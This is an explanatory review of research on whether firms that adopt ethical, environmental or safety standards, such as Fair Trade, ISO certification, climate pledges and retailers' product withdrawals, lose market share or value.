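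The tuna canners also accepted a worse product, because avoiding dolphins meant catching smaller, lower-quality fish instead of the large yellowfin that are well suited to canning. If one canner had done this alone, its rivals could have kept selling better tuna. Because nearly all the tuna on sale after 1990 carried the label, nobody can compare canners that adopted the standard with canners that refused. The study shows that a shared standard need not shrink an industry. But the canners did not rely on one another's promises for long, because the law and a set of trade embargoes soon closed the American market to tuna caught with dolphins.

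### How free entry eats up the growers' premium

Shoppers who pay more for Fair Trade coffee want the money to reach farmers. Farmers' cooperatives adopt the standard too, accepting rules about how they farm and run themselves and, since 2004, paying for their own inspections. De Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015) argue in *Fair Trade and Free Entry* that competition among growers removes most of the benefit to farmers, even when everyone follows the rules.

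Certification gives a cooperative the right to sell all its coffee on Fair Trade terms, but it doesn't supply a buyer. The cooperative sells whatever is left over at the ordinary price. Its net gain on each certified pound is therefore

s × (premium + any amount by which the guaranteed minimum exceeds the market price) − c

where s is the fraction of its certified coffee that it manages to sell as Fair Trade, and c is the cost of certification per pound.

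Suppose the Fair Trade premium is 10 cents a pound, certification costs 3 cents for each pound a cooperative grows, and the market price is above the guaranteed minimum. If cooperatives can sell all their coffee as Fair Trade, they gain 7 cents a pound, and others will want to join. Nobody limits how many can join, and certifiers earn a fee for each inspection, so they have no reason to turn applicants away. But shoppers don't buy more Fair Trade coffee just because more growers are certified, so as cooperatives join, each sells a smaller fraction of its crop as Fair Trade. When that fraction falls to half, the gain is 2 cents a pound. At 30%, the premium averages 3 cents a pound across the whole crop, which only covers certification, so other cooperatives no longer have a reason to join.

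The researchers tested this on the 1997 to 2009 records of an association of about 100 coffee cooperatives in Central America. Good coffee fetches a higher price with or without a label, which makes the Fair Trade premium hard to measure. But the association often sold part of a delivery as Fair Trade and part as ordinary coffee, so the researchers could compare prices for identical beans.

All the association's coffee was certified, but it never sold more than 28% of it as Fair Trade in a year. When the market price was above the guaranteed minimum, the model's predicted Fair Trade share was 30% and the estimated share was 31.6%. The share fell as the premium grew, to as little as 13% during the coffee slump of 2001–2003, when Fair Trade coffee sold for about 60 cents more than ordinary coffee. Any cooperative would have wanted to sell more on Fair Trade terms in those years, so the falling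 share suggests a glut of certified coffee. Averaged over the whole crop, the 60-cent premium was about 10 cents.

Over the 13 years, the net benefit after certification costs averaged 2.5 cents a pound. In the last five years, when market prices were high, certification cost the cooperatives 1.2 cents a pound more than it brought in. The researchers estimated the average benefit to a typical Guatemalan grower at $20–50 a year. The association's average price was 115.0 cents a pound. It would have been 110.7 cents without Fair Trade and 135.4 cents if all the certified coffee had sold on Fair Trade terms, so the growers received about a sixth of the apparent gain from certification.

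Cooperatives that stay certified through lean years may be treating certification as insurance against the next slump in prices. Some cooperatives in Guatemala gave up their certificates after 2006, when coffee prices had recovered, and all of them blamed the cost. Limiting the amount of certified coffee would protect growers already in the scheme but shut out many others who are just as poor.

### Gains in Costa Rica

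Evidence from Costa Rica is more favourable. *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification* (Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn, 2022) covers every coffee mill in the country from 1999 to 2014. Mills buy coffee cherries from farmers, process them and sell the beans.

Here the selection effect probably makes certification look worse than it is. In interviews, certified cooperatives most often told the researchers that producers turned to Fair Trade because they had difficulty selling their coffee otherwise. The researchers therefore compared each mill with itself over time. They also used the fact that certification is worth more when the market price falls below the guaranteed minimum. A mill's other strengths and weaknesses are unlikely to change with the gap between the two prices, so a gain that grows with the gap probably comes from Fair Trade.

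When the guaranteed minimum was above the market price, certified mills got higher prices, sold more coffee and earned more revenue. They were also less likely to close. The rest of the time, certification made no detectable difference.

The increase in the quantity sold matters for market share. The researchers think that farmers delivered more of their crop to certified mills, and less to conventional ones, to get the guaranteed price. If so, certified mills took business from uncertified competitors by offering suppliers better terms, not by attracting shoppers with a label.

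In districts with an average level of certification, farm owners' incomes were 2.2% higher than they would have been with none. Intermediaries, who transport and trade the coffee, earned 2.6% less, partly because the cooperatives had taken over some of their work. Pickers and farm labourers, the poorest group in the coffee sector and 61% of the people working in it, had no detectable gain.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Dragusanu and colleagues estimate that certified producers in Costa Rica sold only 11% of their eligible coffee as Fair Trade, an even smaller share than in the Central American association. Both studies find that producers benefit mainly when coffee prices are low. The biggest difference is that the Costa Rican mill results cover prices, revenue and survival, while de Janvry and colleagues subtract the cost of certification. If they had not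 subtracted it, their cooperatives would have shown a small gain in the last five years too. A modest average gain can still matter a great deal to a mill that would otherwise have closed in a slump.

### Which adopters keep their share

A firm that adopts a standard without raising its price is unlikely to lose many shoppers. In the randomised store tests, labelled goods sold about as well as the same goods without the label, or better. Large American coffee retailers seem to have reached the same conclusion, since most charge the same for Fair Trade coffee as for comparable coffee and presumably absorb the extra cost.

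Whether brands can afford to absorb the cost depends on its size, which can change from year to year. Suppose the label adds 10% to a coffee brand's sales, as it did in the grocery stores. If Fair Trade costs the brand 10 cents a pound, absorbing that cost pays as long as the brand was earning at least $1.10 a pound before. If it costs 60 cents a pound, the gap during the slump, the brand would need to have been earning $6.60, which is more than half the shelf price of the blend.

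An adopter that passes the cost on needs buyers who recognise the label and care about it, and it needs the price increase to be small. For the cheaper coffee, the limit was about 3% of the price. The French roast may have held its share after an 8% increase, and the linen suit sold better with its sign while the cheap clothes did not. The evidence that buyers of more expensive goods are more ethical is weak. The two coffees differed in price by only a dollar, and the blend's buyers could switch to another coffee at the old price. The suit differed from the T-shirts in many ways besides price, including who bought it. An adopter has a reasonable chance of success with an expensive product that has no close substitute, but a poor chance with a cheap product sold beside an identical cheaper one.

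Competitors' responses could change these results. The grocery chain set the price of every coffee on its shelves, so rival roasters could not offer a discount when the French roast cost a dollar more, or put their own certified coffee in the next bin.

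## Do companies that certify their operations or pledge to cut emissions do worse?

Studies that follow whole companies for several years can include the effects of competitors' responses, which a grocery-store study lasting a few weeks cannot, but they lack random assignment. Researchers also rarely record market share. Only one of the main studies of certificates and pledges tracks companies' total sales. Most of the others use stand-ins, such as productivity or share prices, or look only at whether companies changed what they do.

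### Certified management systems

The study of sales is about ISO 9001, a quality standard related to the environmental standard ISO 14001. To be certified, a company writes down how it does its work, and outside auditors check that it follows its own procedures.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted the ISO 9001 quality management standard with similar ones that did not, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among the companies that survived, sales, employment and workers' average earnings grew faster at adopters.

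A company that grows faster than its competitors gains market share, so this is about the closest that research on certificates comes to a direct test, and the result contradicts the claim that adopters lose share. But a selection effect may remain, because matching removes only the differences recorded in the data. An owner who expects to close next year won't pay an auditor, which could explain part of the gap in survival.

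Companies can also recover the cost of ISO 9001 more easily than that of many other standards, because customers get a more reliable product and will usually pay for it. A company that spends the same money on cleaner air for its neighbours has less to offer its customers. The result is therefore better evidence on whether certification itself is a burden than on the effects of safety, labour or environmental standards.

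*Environmental standards and labor productivity* (Delmas and Pekovic, 2013) reported that French firms registered for ISO 14001, organic labelling, fair trade or a similar standard were 16% more productive than the average firm. It used a 2006 survey of 5,220 firms, which found that about a fifth had registered for such a standard but did not distinguish between the standards. The paper measured productivity as value added per employee, where value added is roughly a firm's sales minus what it pays other firms for materials and services.

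The 16% comes from a slip with logarithms. The researchers worked with the logarithm of value added per employee, which averaged 3.90, and estimated that adopting a standard raised it by 0.61. Dividing 0.61 by 3.90 gives 16%. But adding 0.61 to a natural logarithm multiplies the underlying quantity by

exp(0.61) ≈ 1.84

so the estimate really means that adopters were 84% more productive. Even that leaves something out. In the same model, adoption also leads to more staff training, which raises productivity further. With the training included, the multiplier is

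exp(0.61 + 4.04 × 0.16) ≈ 3.5

It is implausible that an environmental certificate more than triples what a worker produces. The more likely explanation is that more productive firms tend to adopt standards, and the researchers' method did not fully remove this selection effect.

Delmas and Pekovic had tried to remove it with instrumental variables. This technique involves finding something that pushes firms towards adopting but has no other connection with productivity, then using only the part of adoption that it explains. They chose two facts about each firm in 2003: whether it guaranteed on-time delivery by contract, and whether it ran a call centre for its clients. They argued that neither should raise productivity directly, but this is hard to accept, since a firm that can promise delivery dates is probably well organised in other ways.

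The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a 9% loss of productivity to nearly a fourfold gain. The data come from a single year, so they can't show whether adopters were already more productive before they adopted the standards, a limit the researchers acknowledge. The study is poor evidence that environmental standards raise productivity, though it gives no sign that they lower it.

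Wagner (2020), in *Global governance in new public environmental management*, asked whether firms certified under ISO 14001 or the Eco-Management and Audit Scheme (EMAS) went further than their certificate required. EMAS is the European Union's own standard, and environmental groups have regarded it as the stricter of the two. He analysed over 2,300 survey responses from European manufacturers, gathered in several countries in 2001 and in Germany until 2016, using regression to adjust for size, industry, market conditions and other recorded differences. Certification had limited effects on preventing pollution and on reducing the harm that products do outside the factory.

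Wagner's study contains no sales figures, and the firms rated their own practices, but it suggests that a certificate may cost a firm little beyond the audit and the staff time. Wagner also cites research in which environmental management systems brought mostly financial benefits and few ecological ones. If certified firms are mainly saving money and tidying their procedures, their good results are weak evidence about firms that spend heavily to protect outsiders.

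Some investors seem to see ISO 14001 as a waste of money. *Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth* (Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn, 2011) describes an event study in which share prices fell after certification at firms that polluted relatively little and did little business abroad. These firms had less pollution to clean up and perhaps fewer foreign customers who insisted on the certificate. Selection effects are a smaller worry in an event study, but share prices reflect expected profit rather than sales.

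### How investors reacted to climate pledges

Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn ran their own event study on Climate Leaders, a programme that the US Environmental Protection Agency started in 2002. A company that joined measured its greenhouse gas emissions and then, usually within a year of joining, announced a goal for reducing them over the next five to ten years. It reported its progress annually. The average goal was a 16% cut over almost seven years. For comparison, the researchers included companies that endorsed the ten principles of Ceres, a network of environmental groups. The principles commit a company to actions such as conserving energy and reporting on its progress, but they don't include a numerical target.

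The study started with 253 companies. It excluded companies that were privately held or listed abroad, companies whose announcement couldn't be dated, and announcements that coincided with other important news, which left 117 announcements between 1993 and 2008. It then compared the change in each company's share price with the market's, from the day before the announcement to the day after.

Companies that joined Climate Leaders lost 1.0% of their value on average, and companies that announced a goal lost another 1.1%. Leaving out the financial crisis of autumn 2008, 39 of the joiners lost value and 19 gained. Their average loss was $3 billion. Since 1% of the average member's $93 billion value is only $0.9 billion, some of the largest companies probably lost much more than 1%. Companies that endorsed the Ceres principles had no detectable loss.

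Share prices fell most at companies with high growth expectations, meaning that their market value was large relative to the book value of their assets, and at companies whose rules gave shareholders few rights. Investors may have thought that a fast-growing company would struggle to cut its emissions, or would take the money from better projects. They may also have read the pledge as a hint that the company had run out of better projects. Where shareholders have few rights, managers can more easily pursue an aim they care about at the owners' expense.

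Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn conclude that investors expected the emissions cuts to cost more than they would bring in. The Ceres principles were too vague for anyone to tell what, if anything, they would cost. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn point to pressure from activists and weak oversight of managers to explain why companies joined anyway. Companies were more likely to join if they had faced shareholder resolutions on climate change or had weak shareholder rights.

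The researchers admit that joining could also have revealed some other bad news about the company. They found little sign that companies used the pledge to distract from bad news on the same day, since most of the competing news they had screened out was good.

If investors had expected the companies that joined to lose customers, competitors' shares should have risen, because those customers would have gone to them. Competitors' shares did not move detectably when a company joined. When a company announced a specific goal, competitors' shares fell along with its own, perhaps because investors thought regulation of the whole industry had become more likely. This pattern fits an expected rise in costs better than an expected loss of market share. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the average company had about 35 listed competitors, and a modest gain spread among so many would be hard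 to detect.

### Why companies with strict standards were worth more

An earlier study seems to contradict this one. INFORMS's *Tough Environmental Standards Yield Unexpected Profits for Multinationals, Study Reports* (2000), a press release from the association that published the research, describes work by Glen Dowell, Stuart Hart and Bernard Yeung on 89 large American manufacturing and mining companies. All of them operated in poorer countries, where environmental rules were often lax. Some followed the local rules, some applied American standards abroad, and some held their plants everywhere to a single internal standard stricter than any country's law.

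The companies with a strict worldwide standard were worth about $10.4 billion more than those that applied American standards, after adjustment for their physical assets, their debts and how international they were. The researchers used Tobin's q rather than profits. Tobin's q is a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its physical assets. A high q means that investors value something beyond the buildings and machines, such as a brand, a technology or good management.

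It is hard to establish whether strict standards raise a company's value or the reverse. A strict standard might raise value by cutting waste or preventing a scandal. But a valuable company can also better afford a strict standard, and good managers may both raise a company's value and run cleaner plants. The researchers tested whether companies that tightened their standards in one year were worth more in a later one, but could not tell. They mention that a high q may simply be a sign of a better company.

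The size of the figure is another reason for doubt. Nearly 60% of the companies had a strict worldwide standard and fewer than 30% followed local rules, so the comparison group, companies applying American standards, was fairly small. One or two exceptional companies in it could shift the result a good deal.

Climate Leaders shows how both findings could be true. In the year before their announcements, two-thirds of the companies that Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn studied already had a higher market value relative to book value than the typical company in their industry. Simply comparing members with non-members might therefore have suggested that climate pledges make companies more valuable, even though members' shares fell when they made the pledge. The event study is the better guide to what investors thought of adopting a standard. The comparison of multinationals does show that a company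 can have a strict standard and be very successful, which rules out the most extreme version of the claim.

### Did the pledges change anything?

What a pledge actually costs depends on whether the company does what it said, and for climate pledges the record is poor.

Banks are an unusually clear case. More than 138 of them, with over 40% of the world's banking assets, joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which has since shut down. Each pledged to align its lending with net-zero emissions by 2050 and to set targets for 2030 or sooner that named the industries it would tackle first. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) examines lending after these pledges using European Central Bank records, which cover nearly every business loan in the euro area above a small minimum.

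The banks that joined were larger than others and lent more to polluting industries, so a straight comparison would mislead. The researchers therefore used a before-and-after comparison with a control group, and also subtracted changes in lending to other industries:

effect = (change in lending to targeted industries − change in lending to other industries, at net-zero banks) − (the same difference at other banks)

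In an earlier version of the paper, Sastry and colleagues reported that net-zero banks reduced credit to the industries they had targeted, but no more than banks without a pledge did. A before-and-after comparison of the net-zero banks alone would have made the pledges look effective.

The data rule out a difference of more than 2.6%. Net-zero banks also didn't charge polluters higher interest or increase their funding of renewable power. Sastry and colleagues then tested the argument, made by some bankers, that it is better to keep lending to polluters and press them to improve. Companies that borrowed from net-zero banks were no more likely to set climate targets of their own, and their verified emissions did not fall significantly. After the larger banks joined, their ESG ratings (scores that agencies give companies for their environmental, social and governance record) rose substantially.

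Banks sell loans, and their lending is also what the net-zero pledge was supposed to change. The banks that made the pledge kept their share of lending to polluters because they continued to make those loans.

Many manufacturers and other companies pledged to cut their own emissions by 2020. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu examined 1,041 companies with targets for that year. Of these, 633 (61%) reported meeting their targets, 88 (8%) reported missing them, and 320 (31%) never disclosed a result. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, whose financial statements in 2020 did not mention its old target but included new ones for 2025 and 2045.

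Some of the 320 companies had replaced their target with a more ambitious one, so a missing result doesn't always mean failure. But where the target that disappeared was for a company's total emissions, the researchers could calculate the outcome from its published figures, and 63% of those companies would have missed it. If the same rate applied to all 320, about 200 more companies failed, and the failure rate was around 28% instead of 8%. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15% of them happened in 2020.

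Companies that missed their emissions targets faced almost no penalty. Jiang and colleagues found no significant fall in share prices when the results came out, and no significant increase in bad press or shareholder protests in the following year. Environmental ratings did not fall significantly either, except that the rating agency MSCI marked down companies that had missed unambitious targets. One reason is that few people knew about the failures. Of the 78 failing companies whose sustainability reports the researchers could find, only 26 admitted the failure, and the media covered only three of the companies that failed.

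Those three companies, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, had all admitted missing their targets. Over roughly the two weeks around the news stories, shares in Kraft Heinz fell 5.8% relative to the market, and shares in FedEx fell 4.2%. Two companies are far too few to establish an effect, and other news may have moved the shares. If there is a penalty, it seems to fall on companies that admit missing a target and not on those that quietly delete one.

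Announcing a target, on the other hand, brought better press and higher environmental ratings. It had no detectable effect on share prices, unlike the goals companies set under Climate Leaders. This may be because Climate Leaders members worked with a government agency and reported to it every year, so investors had more reason to think they would spend the money. Or investors may have learned since 2008 that many climate targets are not met.

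### What an empty pledge cannot show

Empty pledges, like lax standards, hide the cost of complying. Across a group of adopters,

average loss = fraction that comply × loss from complying

Suppose that complying with a standard lowers a company's market share by four percentage points, and that one in four adopters complies. The average adopter then loses one point, which a study could easily miss. If no adopter complies, the average loss is zero, however large the loss from complying would have been. This is roughly what happened with the net-zero banks, so their experience doesn't show that a bank can turn polluters away without losing market share.

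If investors thought a Climate Leaders company had only an even chance of carrying out its plans, a 1.1% fall implies that they expected full compliance to cost about 2.2% of the company's value.

Some pledges do lead to real cuts in pollution. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017) examined about 12,000 American factories to see how companies in the 33/50 programme reduced their toxic chemicals. Companies with more to gain from joining might have cleaned up anyway, so the study used the order in which the government invited companies to join. The first invitations went to the 600 companies that released most of the programme's 17 target chemicals. An early invitation made a company more likely to join and, after adjustment for the company's earlier emissions, should have had little other influence on how its factories handled waste. This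 is a more believable instrument than the French call centres, although the biggest polluters may have been under other pressures at the time.

Joining the programme made factories 9% to 35% more likely to take steps against pollution, such as replacing a toxic solvent or treating waste before its release. Waste treatment continued after the programme ended in 1995, but the changes that prevented waste in the first place did not last. Unlike the banks, these companies acted to reduce pollution, so their sales would be a fair test of the claim, but McGuire and colleagues studied only what happened to the waste.

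The table shows what each study recorded about compliance and about business results.

| Study | Standard | What it shows about compliance | Business outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Toffel | ISO 9001 | Companies held an audited certificate | Sales growth, close to market share |
| Delmas and Pekovic | ISO 14001, organic, fair trade and others | Firms were registered; staff had more training | Value added per employee |
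| Wagner | ISO 14001 and EMAS | Limited extra action, by firms' own account | None |
| Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn | Climate Leaders and Ceres | Nothing | Share price |
| INFORMS | One strict worldwide standard | Which standard each company used | Market value |
| Sastry and colleagues | Net-zero pledges by banks | No change in lending | Share of lending to polluters |
| Jiang and colleagues | Emissions targets for 2020 | Met, missed or vanished | Share price |
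| McGuire and colleagues | 33/50 | Factories took more steps against pollution | None |

Researchers can't avoid this problem by studying only the companies that kept their promises, because companies are more likely to keep promises that cost little. In the data on 2020 targets, the industries with the highest success rates were health care, finance, property and information technology, which emit relatively little carbon. The lowest rates were in materials and energy, where cutting emissions can mean rebuilding a plant. Only two energy companies reported missing their targets, but 39% of the industry's targets disappeared from company reports.

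## What happened to firms that paid for safety or gave up sales for it?

When a drugstore chain stops selling cigarettes or a carmaker installs safety equipment, the firm has clearly complied, so these cases avoid the problem of empty pledges. But each case involves only one firm, and something else was usually changing at the same time, which makes the effect of the safety decision hard to isolate.

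### Ford's 1956 safety campaign

The best-known case is Ford's safety campaign for its 1956 cars, which is supposed to have failed. According to a note from The Henry Ford museum, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, many in the car industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell." In a harsher version of the story, the campaign drove buyers from Ford to Chevrolet.

According to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, every 1956 Ford had stronger door latches, a steering wheel that gave way slowly in a crash and a mirror that was less likely to scatter glass. Buyers could add crash padding for $16, or padding and seat belts for $25, and Ford supplied both at cost. Belts cost Ford about $5 each, so putting five in every car would have cost more than $37.5 million, and Ford left them optional. It also raised its advertising budget by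 30% to $21.8 million and set aside a third of that to promote safety.

The advertisements began in September 1955. General Motors, which owned Chevrolet, pulled ahead in late December, and in January Ford's managers ordered a return to styling and performance. The new advertisements appeared in March.

Ronan's figures for shares of the American car market do not show a collapse.

| | 1955 | 1956 | 1957 |
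|---|---|---|---|
| Ford brand | 21.9% | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| Chevrolet | 22.8% | 26.3% | 24.3% |
| Ford Motor Company, all brands | 27.6% | 28.4% | 30.4% |

Ford sold fewer cars in 1956 than in 1955, but the industry shrank by about 15%, and Ford's market share rose. Ford's share of the combined sales of Ford and Chevrolet fell from 49% to 47%. Chevrolet gained 3.5 points of the total market, but General Motors as a whole stayed at 50.8%, so its other brands, such as Pontiac and Oldsmobile, lost as much as Chevrolet gained.

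Even the gap with Chevrolet is uncertain. Michigan AIS's *Sales Ad Saturday*, a car enthusiasts' page, reports that production fell 8% at Chevrolet and only 3% at Ford, which would mean Ford gained slightly on Chevrolet. It also says each company accused the other of registering unsold cars to inflate its sales.

The timing is the best evidence for the legend. Around February, when the safety advertisements were still running, Ford Motor Company had about 27% of the market. By the end of the model year, after Ford had dropped safety from its advertisements, it had about 28.5%. So the campaign may have reduced its share slightly. But Chevrolet had just restyled its cars and was winning stock-car races, while Ford's cars had hardly changed, and that could explain a difference this small.

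Some buyers wanted the safety equipment. In a Ford survey, 14% of those who bought a 1956 Ford gave safety as their most important reason. About 11% of the cars were ordered with seat belts, and Ford said 45% were ordered with padding, compared with only 4% for power steering in its first year. Ford needed 1,000 belt buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month, and it could not keep its dealers stocked. Some Ford officials believed the company had sold 200,000 more cars than it would have without the campaign, though nobody can check that.

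Ford may have had other reasons to stop. Ronan reports that several critics, including the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, believed General Motors executives had pressed their former colleagues at Ford to end the campaign because they feared that talk of crashes would put people off driving. General Motors had meanwhile begun to offer seat belts, so Ford's lead in safety was already shrinking.

Ford kept the Lifeguard safety package after it dropped the advertising, and in 1957 its main brand outsold Chevrolet. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* suggests that most buyers ignored the safety message, which fits the sales figures better than the idea that it greatly hurt or helped sales. The case is a weak test of whether adopters lose share, because the features that would have cost Ford most were optional and the buyers who wanted them paid for them.

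### Volvo and the crash ratings

Volvo went further than Ford. Its engineer Nils Bohlin designed the three-point belt, with one strap across the chest and one across the hips. According to Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*, Volvo introduced it in cars for its home market in 1959, fitted belts in the front seats of all its cars by 1963, and let every other carmaker use the design for free.

Volvo survived and became known for safety, but this does not prove that its seat belt was profitable. Volvo gave the design away, losing licence fees and any lasting advantage the belt might have given it over rivals. If Volvo gained customers in the long run, its reputation is a more likely cause than a belt that competitors could copy, and the effect of a reputation built over decades is hard to separate from that of everything else about the cars.

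Published crash ratings allow a better test. Most drivers never find out how well their car protects them in a serious crash, so crash protection is close to a credence attribute. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American non-profit set up by insurers, crashes cars in a laboratory and names the best performers Top Safety Picks.

Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, tested whether the award itself changed new-car registrations in Texas between 2014 and 2019. Simply comparing sales of cars with and without the award would mislead, because safer cars may also be better in other ways. The institute revises its requirements each year, so a car with the same test results can win the award in one year and miss it in another. Duong and Scott used these changes to estimate the award's effect while holding the results of eight tests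 constant.

The award raised demand for a model by about 11%. The average model had 0.6% of the market, so a typical winner's share would rise to about 0.66%. A price cut is an unlikely explanation, because carmakers published their list prices before the awards came out. Advertising is more likely, since dealers and manufacturers promote the award. Duong and Scott count that advertising as part of the award's effect.

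Part of the gain may have come from the same company's other cars. To control for differences between brands, Duong and Scott compared each model with others of the same brand in the same city and year. If a buyer switched from one Toyota to another because of the award, the winning model gained a sale, the comparison model lost one, and Toyota's market share did not change. The study also leaves out the cost of building the safer car. It does show that a carmaker can win buyers with independently verified safety, but no comparable award was available to Ford in 1956.

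The institute's own surveys of dealers found larger sales increases over a shorter time. Volvo's S60 did well in a new crash test in August 2012. *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test* reports that dealers who gave figures sold 41% more S60s in the week after the announcement than in the week before, and 18% more Volvos overall. *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* reports that sales of the well-rated Subaru Forester rose 14% while those of the poorly rated Jeep Patriot fell 2%. The overall rise in Volvo sales suggests that a rating can help a whole brand. But a week is a short period, only some dealers gave figures, and the institute had an interest in showing that its ratings matter.

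### Retailers that stopped selling something

A retailer that abandons a product gives up its share of that market by choice. What happens to the firm as a whole depends on two further amounts:

fall in total sales = sales of the abandoned product + other sales lost with it − new sales gained

The second term includes the crisps and soft drinks that smokers used to buy with their cigarettes, and everything that customers who leave in anger used to buy.

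The drugstore chain CVS announced in February 2014 that it would stop selling tobacco, and it had done so by September. It gave up about $2 billion in yearly sales, according to *CVS to Pour $50 Million Into New Anti-Smoking Efforts* (Wahba, 2016). That was roughly a tenth of what its stores sold apart from prescriptions, but only 1.6% of the company's 2013 revenue.

At CVS stores open in both years being compared, front-of-store sales fell by 4.0% in 2014. Drug Store News reports that about 3.5 points of that drop came from losing sales of tobacco and the goods smokers bought with it. Sales fell by another 5.0% in 2015, when CVS put the effect at 5.2 points. Without those effects, sales would have changed by about −0.5% in 2014 and +0.2% in 2015, compared with −0.5% in 2013, before the decision. So the trend in other front-of-store sales stayed about the same, though the adjusted figures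 depend on CVS's estimate of how much smokers would have bought along with their cigarettes.

CVS's total revenue rose from $126.8 billion in 2013 to $153.3 billion in 2015, but little of that growth can be credited to the tobacco decision. In those years CVS bought other companies, including Omnicare, which supplies drugs to care homes, and expanded its business managing prescriptions for employers and insurers. Those clients want healthier members and might prefer a company that has given up cigarettes, but CVS's chief medical officer told Wahba that the anti-smoking work helped with these clients only "at the margin" and that lowering their drug costs mattered more. Walgreens and Rite Aid, the main rival chains, kept selling tobacco.

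A firm that gives up a low-margin product can lose sales without losing much profit. CVS's profit held up better than its sales after it stopped selling tobacco. The change raised the average profit margin at the front of its stores, and operating profit in the retail division grew in both 2014 and 2015.

**Dick's and assault-style rifles.** In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Two weeks later Dick's Sporting Goods announced it would stop selling assault-style rifles at its 35 Field & Stream stores. It also stopped selling high-capacity magazines and raised the minimum age for buying a gun to 21.

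Estimates of what Dick's Sporting Goods lost by halting assault-weapons sales differ by a factor of two. Fox 29's *Dick's Sporting Goods reports $150M in lost sales after halting assault-weapons sales* puts the loss at $150 million, or 1.7% of annual revenue. TriplePundit reports that executives calculated a loss of $250 million, and Fortune (2019) gives about $300 million for 2018, which would be around 3.4% of revenue. Wahba (2018) noted at the time, in *Dick’s CEO Says Its Assault Rifle Ban Will Weigh On Sales*, that sales were already under pressure when Dick's made the decision, so it is unclear exactly how much of the decline the decision caused.

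Dick's earned a thin margin on guns, but hunters who came in for one bought other things too, and losing those purchases mattered more than losing the gun sales. Many hunters left for Cabela's, Bass Pro and local dealers. "The ones that are mad at us, we've lost them," the chief executive, Ed Stack, told Fortune.

Dick's later made up the loss through clothing sales, according to a Harvard Business School case study cited in Axios' *What happened when Dick's Sporting Goods took a stand on guns* (2022). This shows that Dick's could afford the decision, but not that the decision was profitable. If clothing sales would have grown anyway, Dick's would have sold even more by keeping the hunters' business. Other retailers, including Walmart and Kroger, soon matched one part of the policy by raising their own minimum age for gun buyers to 21.

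**Walmart and ammunition.** Walmart is unusual in having published a forecast of its own loss of market share. In August 2019 a gunman killed more than 20 people in its store in El Paso, Texas. A month later Walmart decided to stop selling ammunition for handguns and for some rifles, including types that fit military-style weapons. Its chief executive expected the company to lose more than half of its share of the American ammunition market to competitors, going from about 20% to between 6% and 9%, and probably towards the lower end (McMillon 2019, *McMillon to Associates*).

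The effect on Walmart as a whole was far smaller. Painter used smartphone location data to count visits to Walmart stores and nearby competitors. According to ProMarket's *Pursuing Stakeholder Capitalism Is an Impossible Task When Stakeholders Have Different Beliefs* (2020), visits to Walmart fell by 3.3% relative to competitors and returned to normal after three months. Visits rose by 3% in strongly Democratic counties but fell by more than 8% in strongly Republican ones, where they were still 8% lower after five months. Some shoppers who avoided Walmart presumably went to those competitors, so the comparison probably overstates Walmart's loss.

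*The effects of CEO activism* (Hou and Poliquin, 2023) also used phone data and found that visits fell 3% at stores whose chief executives had backed gun control. UCLA Anderson Review reports that conservative shoppers began to return after about four weeks, and estimates the lost sales at $800 million to $1.1 billion, about 0.2% of Walmart's yearly revenue. The two studies differ on Democratic counties, where Hou and Poliquin found little change.

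Neither study can separate the effect of ending the ammunition sales from the effect of Walmart's political stance. In the same memo, McMillon asked customers not to carry guns openly in the stores and urged Congress to strengthen background checks. Someone who never bought ammunition at Walmart could have stayed away because of those requests.

A political stance can also bring customers in. Conway and Boxell (2024), in *Consuming Values*, studied controversial stances by American companies, using card payments that cover about a fifth of US consumer spending. They used each company's past sales, and those of thousands of other firms, to estimate what it would have sold without its stance. The latest results, summarised in BFI's *Consuming Values* (2026), cover 116 stances. A stance that a quarter of consumers had heard about raised the company's revenue by about 3% the next month. People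 who strongly agreed with the stance spent 19% more at the company, while those who strongly disagreed spent 12% less.

In the 2024 draft, the average gain in later months was too small to distinguish from zero. Many of these stances were only statements or advertisements, so the companies gave up nothing to make them. Still, the split helps explain Walmart's loss. When a refusal becomes a political dispute, as Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms did, the effect on sales depends largely on which side the firm's existing customers take.

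### Safer workplaces

Shoppers can't tell from a product how safe the factory was, even after using it, so a manufacturer that spends money on protecting its workers can't count on shoppers to reward it. It has to recover the cost some other way, such as through fewer stoppages or lower insurance bills.

In *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (2014), Lo, Pagell and colleagues studied 211 listed American manufacturers that had adopted OHSAS 18001. This was then the best-known international standard for managing health and safety at work and, like ISO 14001, a certified management system. Safety records, sales growth, productivity and profitability all improved more at adopters than at comparable firms. The gains were larger where operations were complex and tightly linked, so that a fault in one place could quickly spread.

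Like the ISO 9001 result, this result counts against the claim that adopters lose share. The same selection effect could bias it, though, because managers may seek a certificate when business is going well or when a large new customer asks for one.

Inspections in California avoid that problem because the state's safety regulator picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the control group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no sign of harm to sales, employment, credit ratings or the firms' survival.

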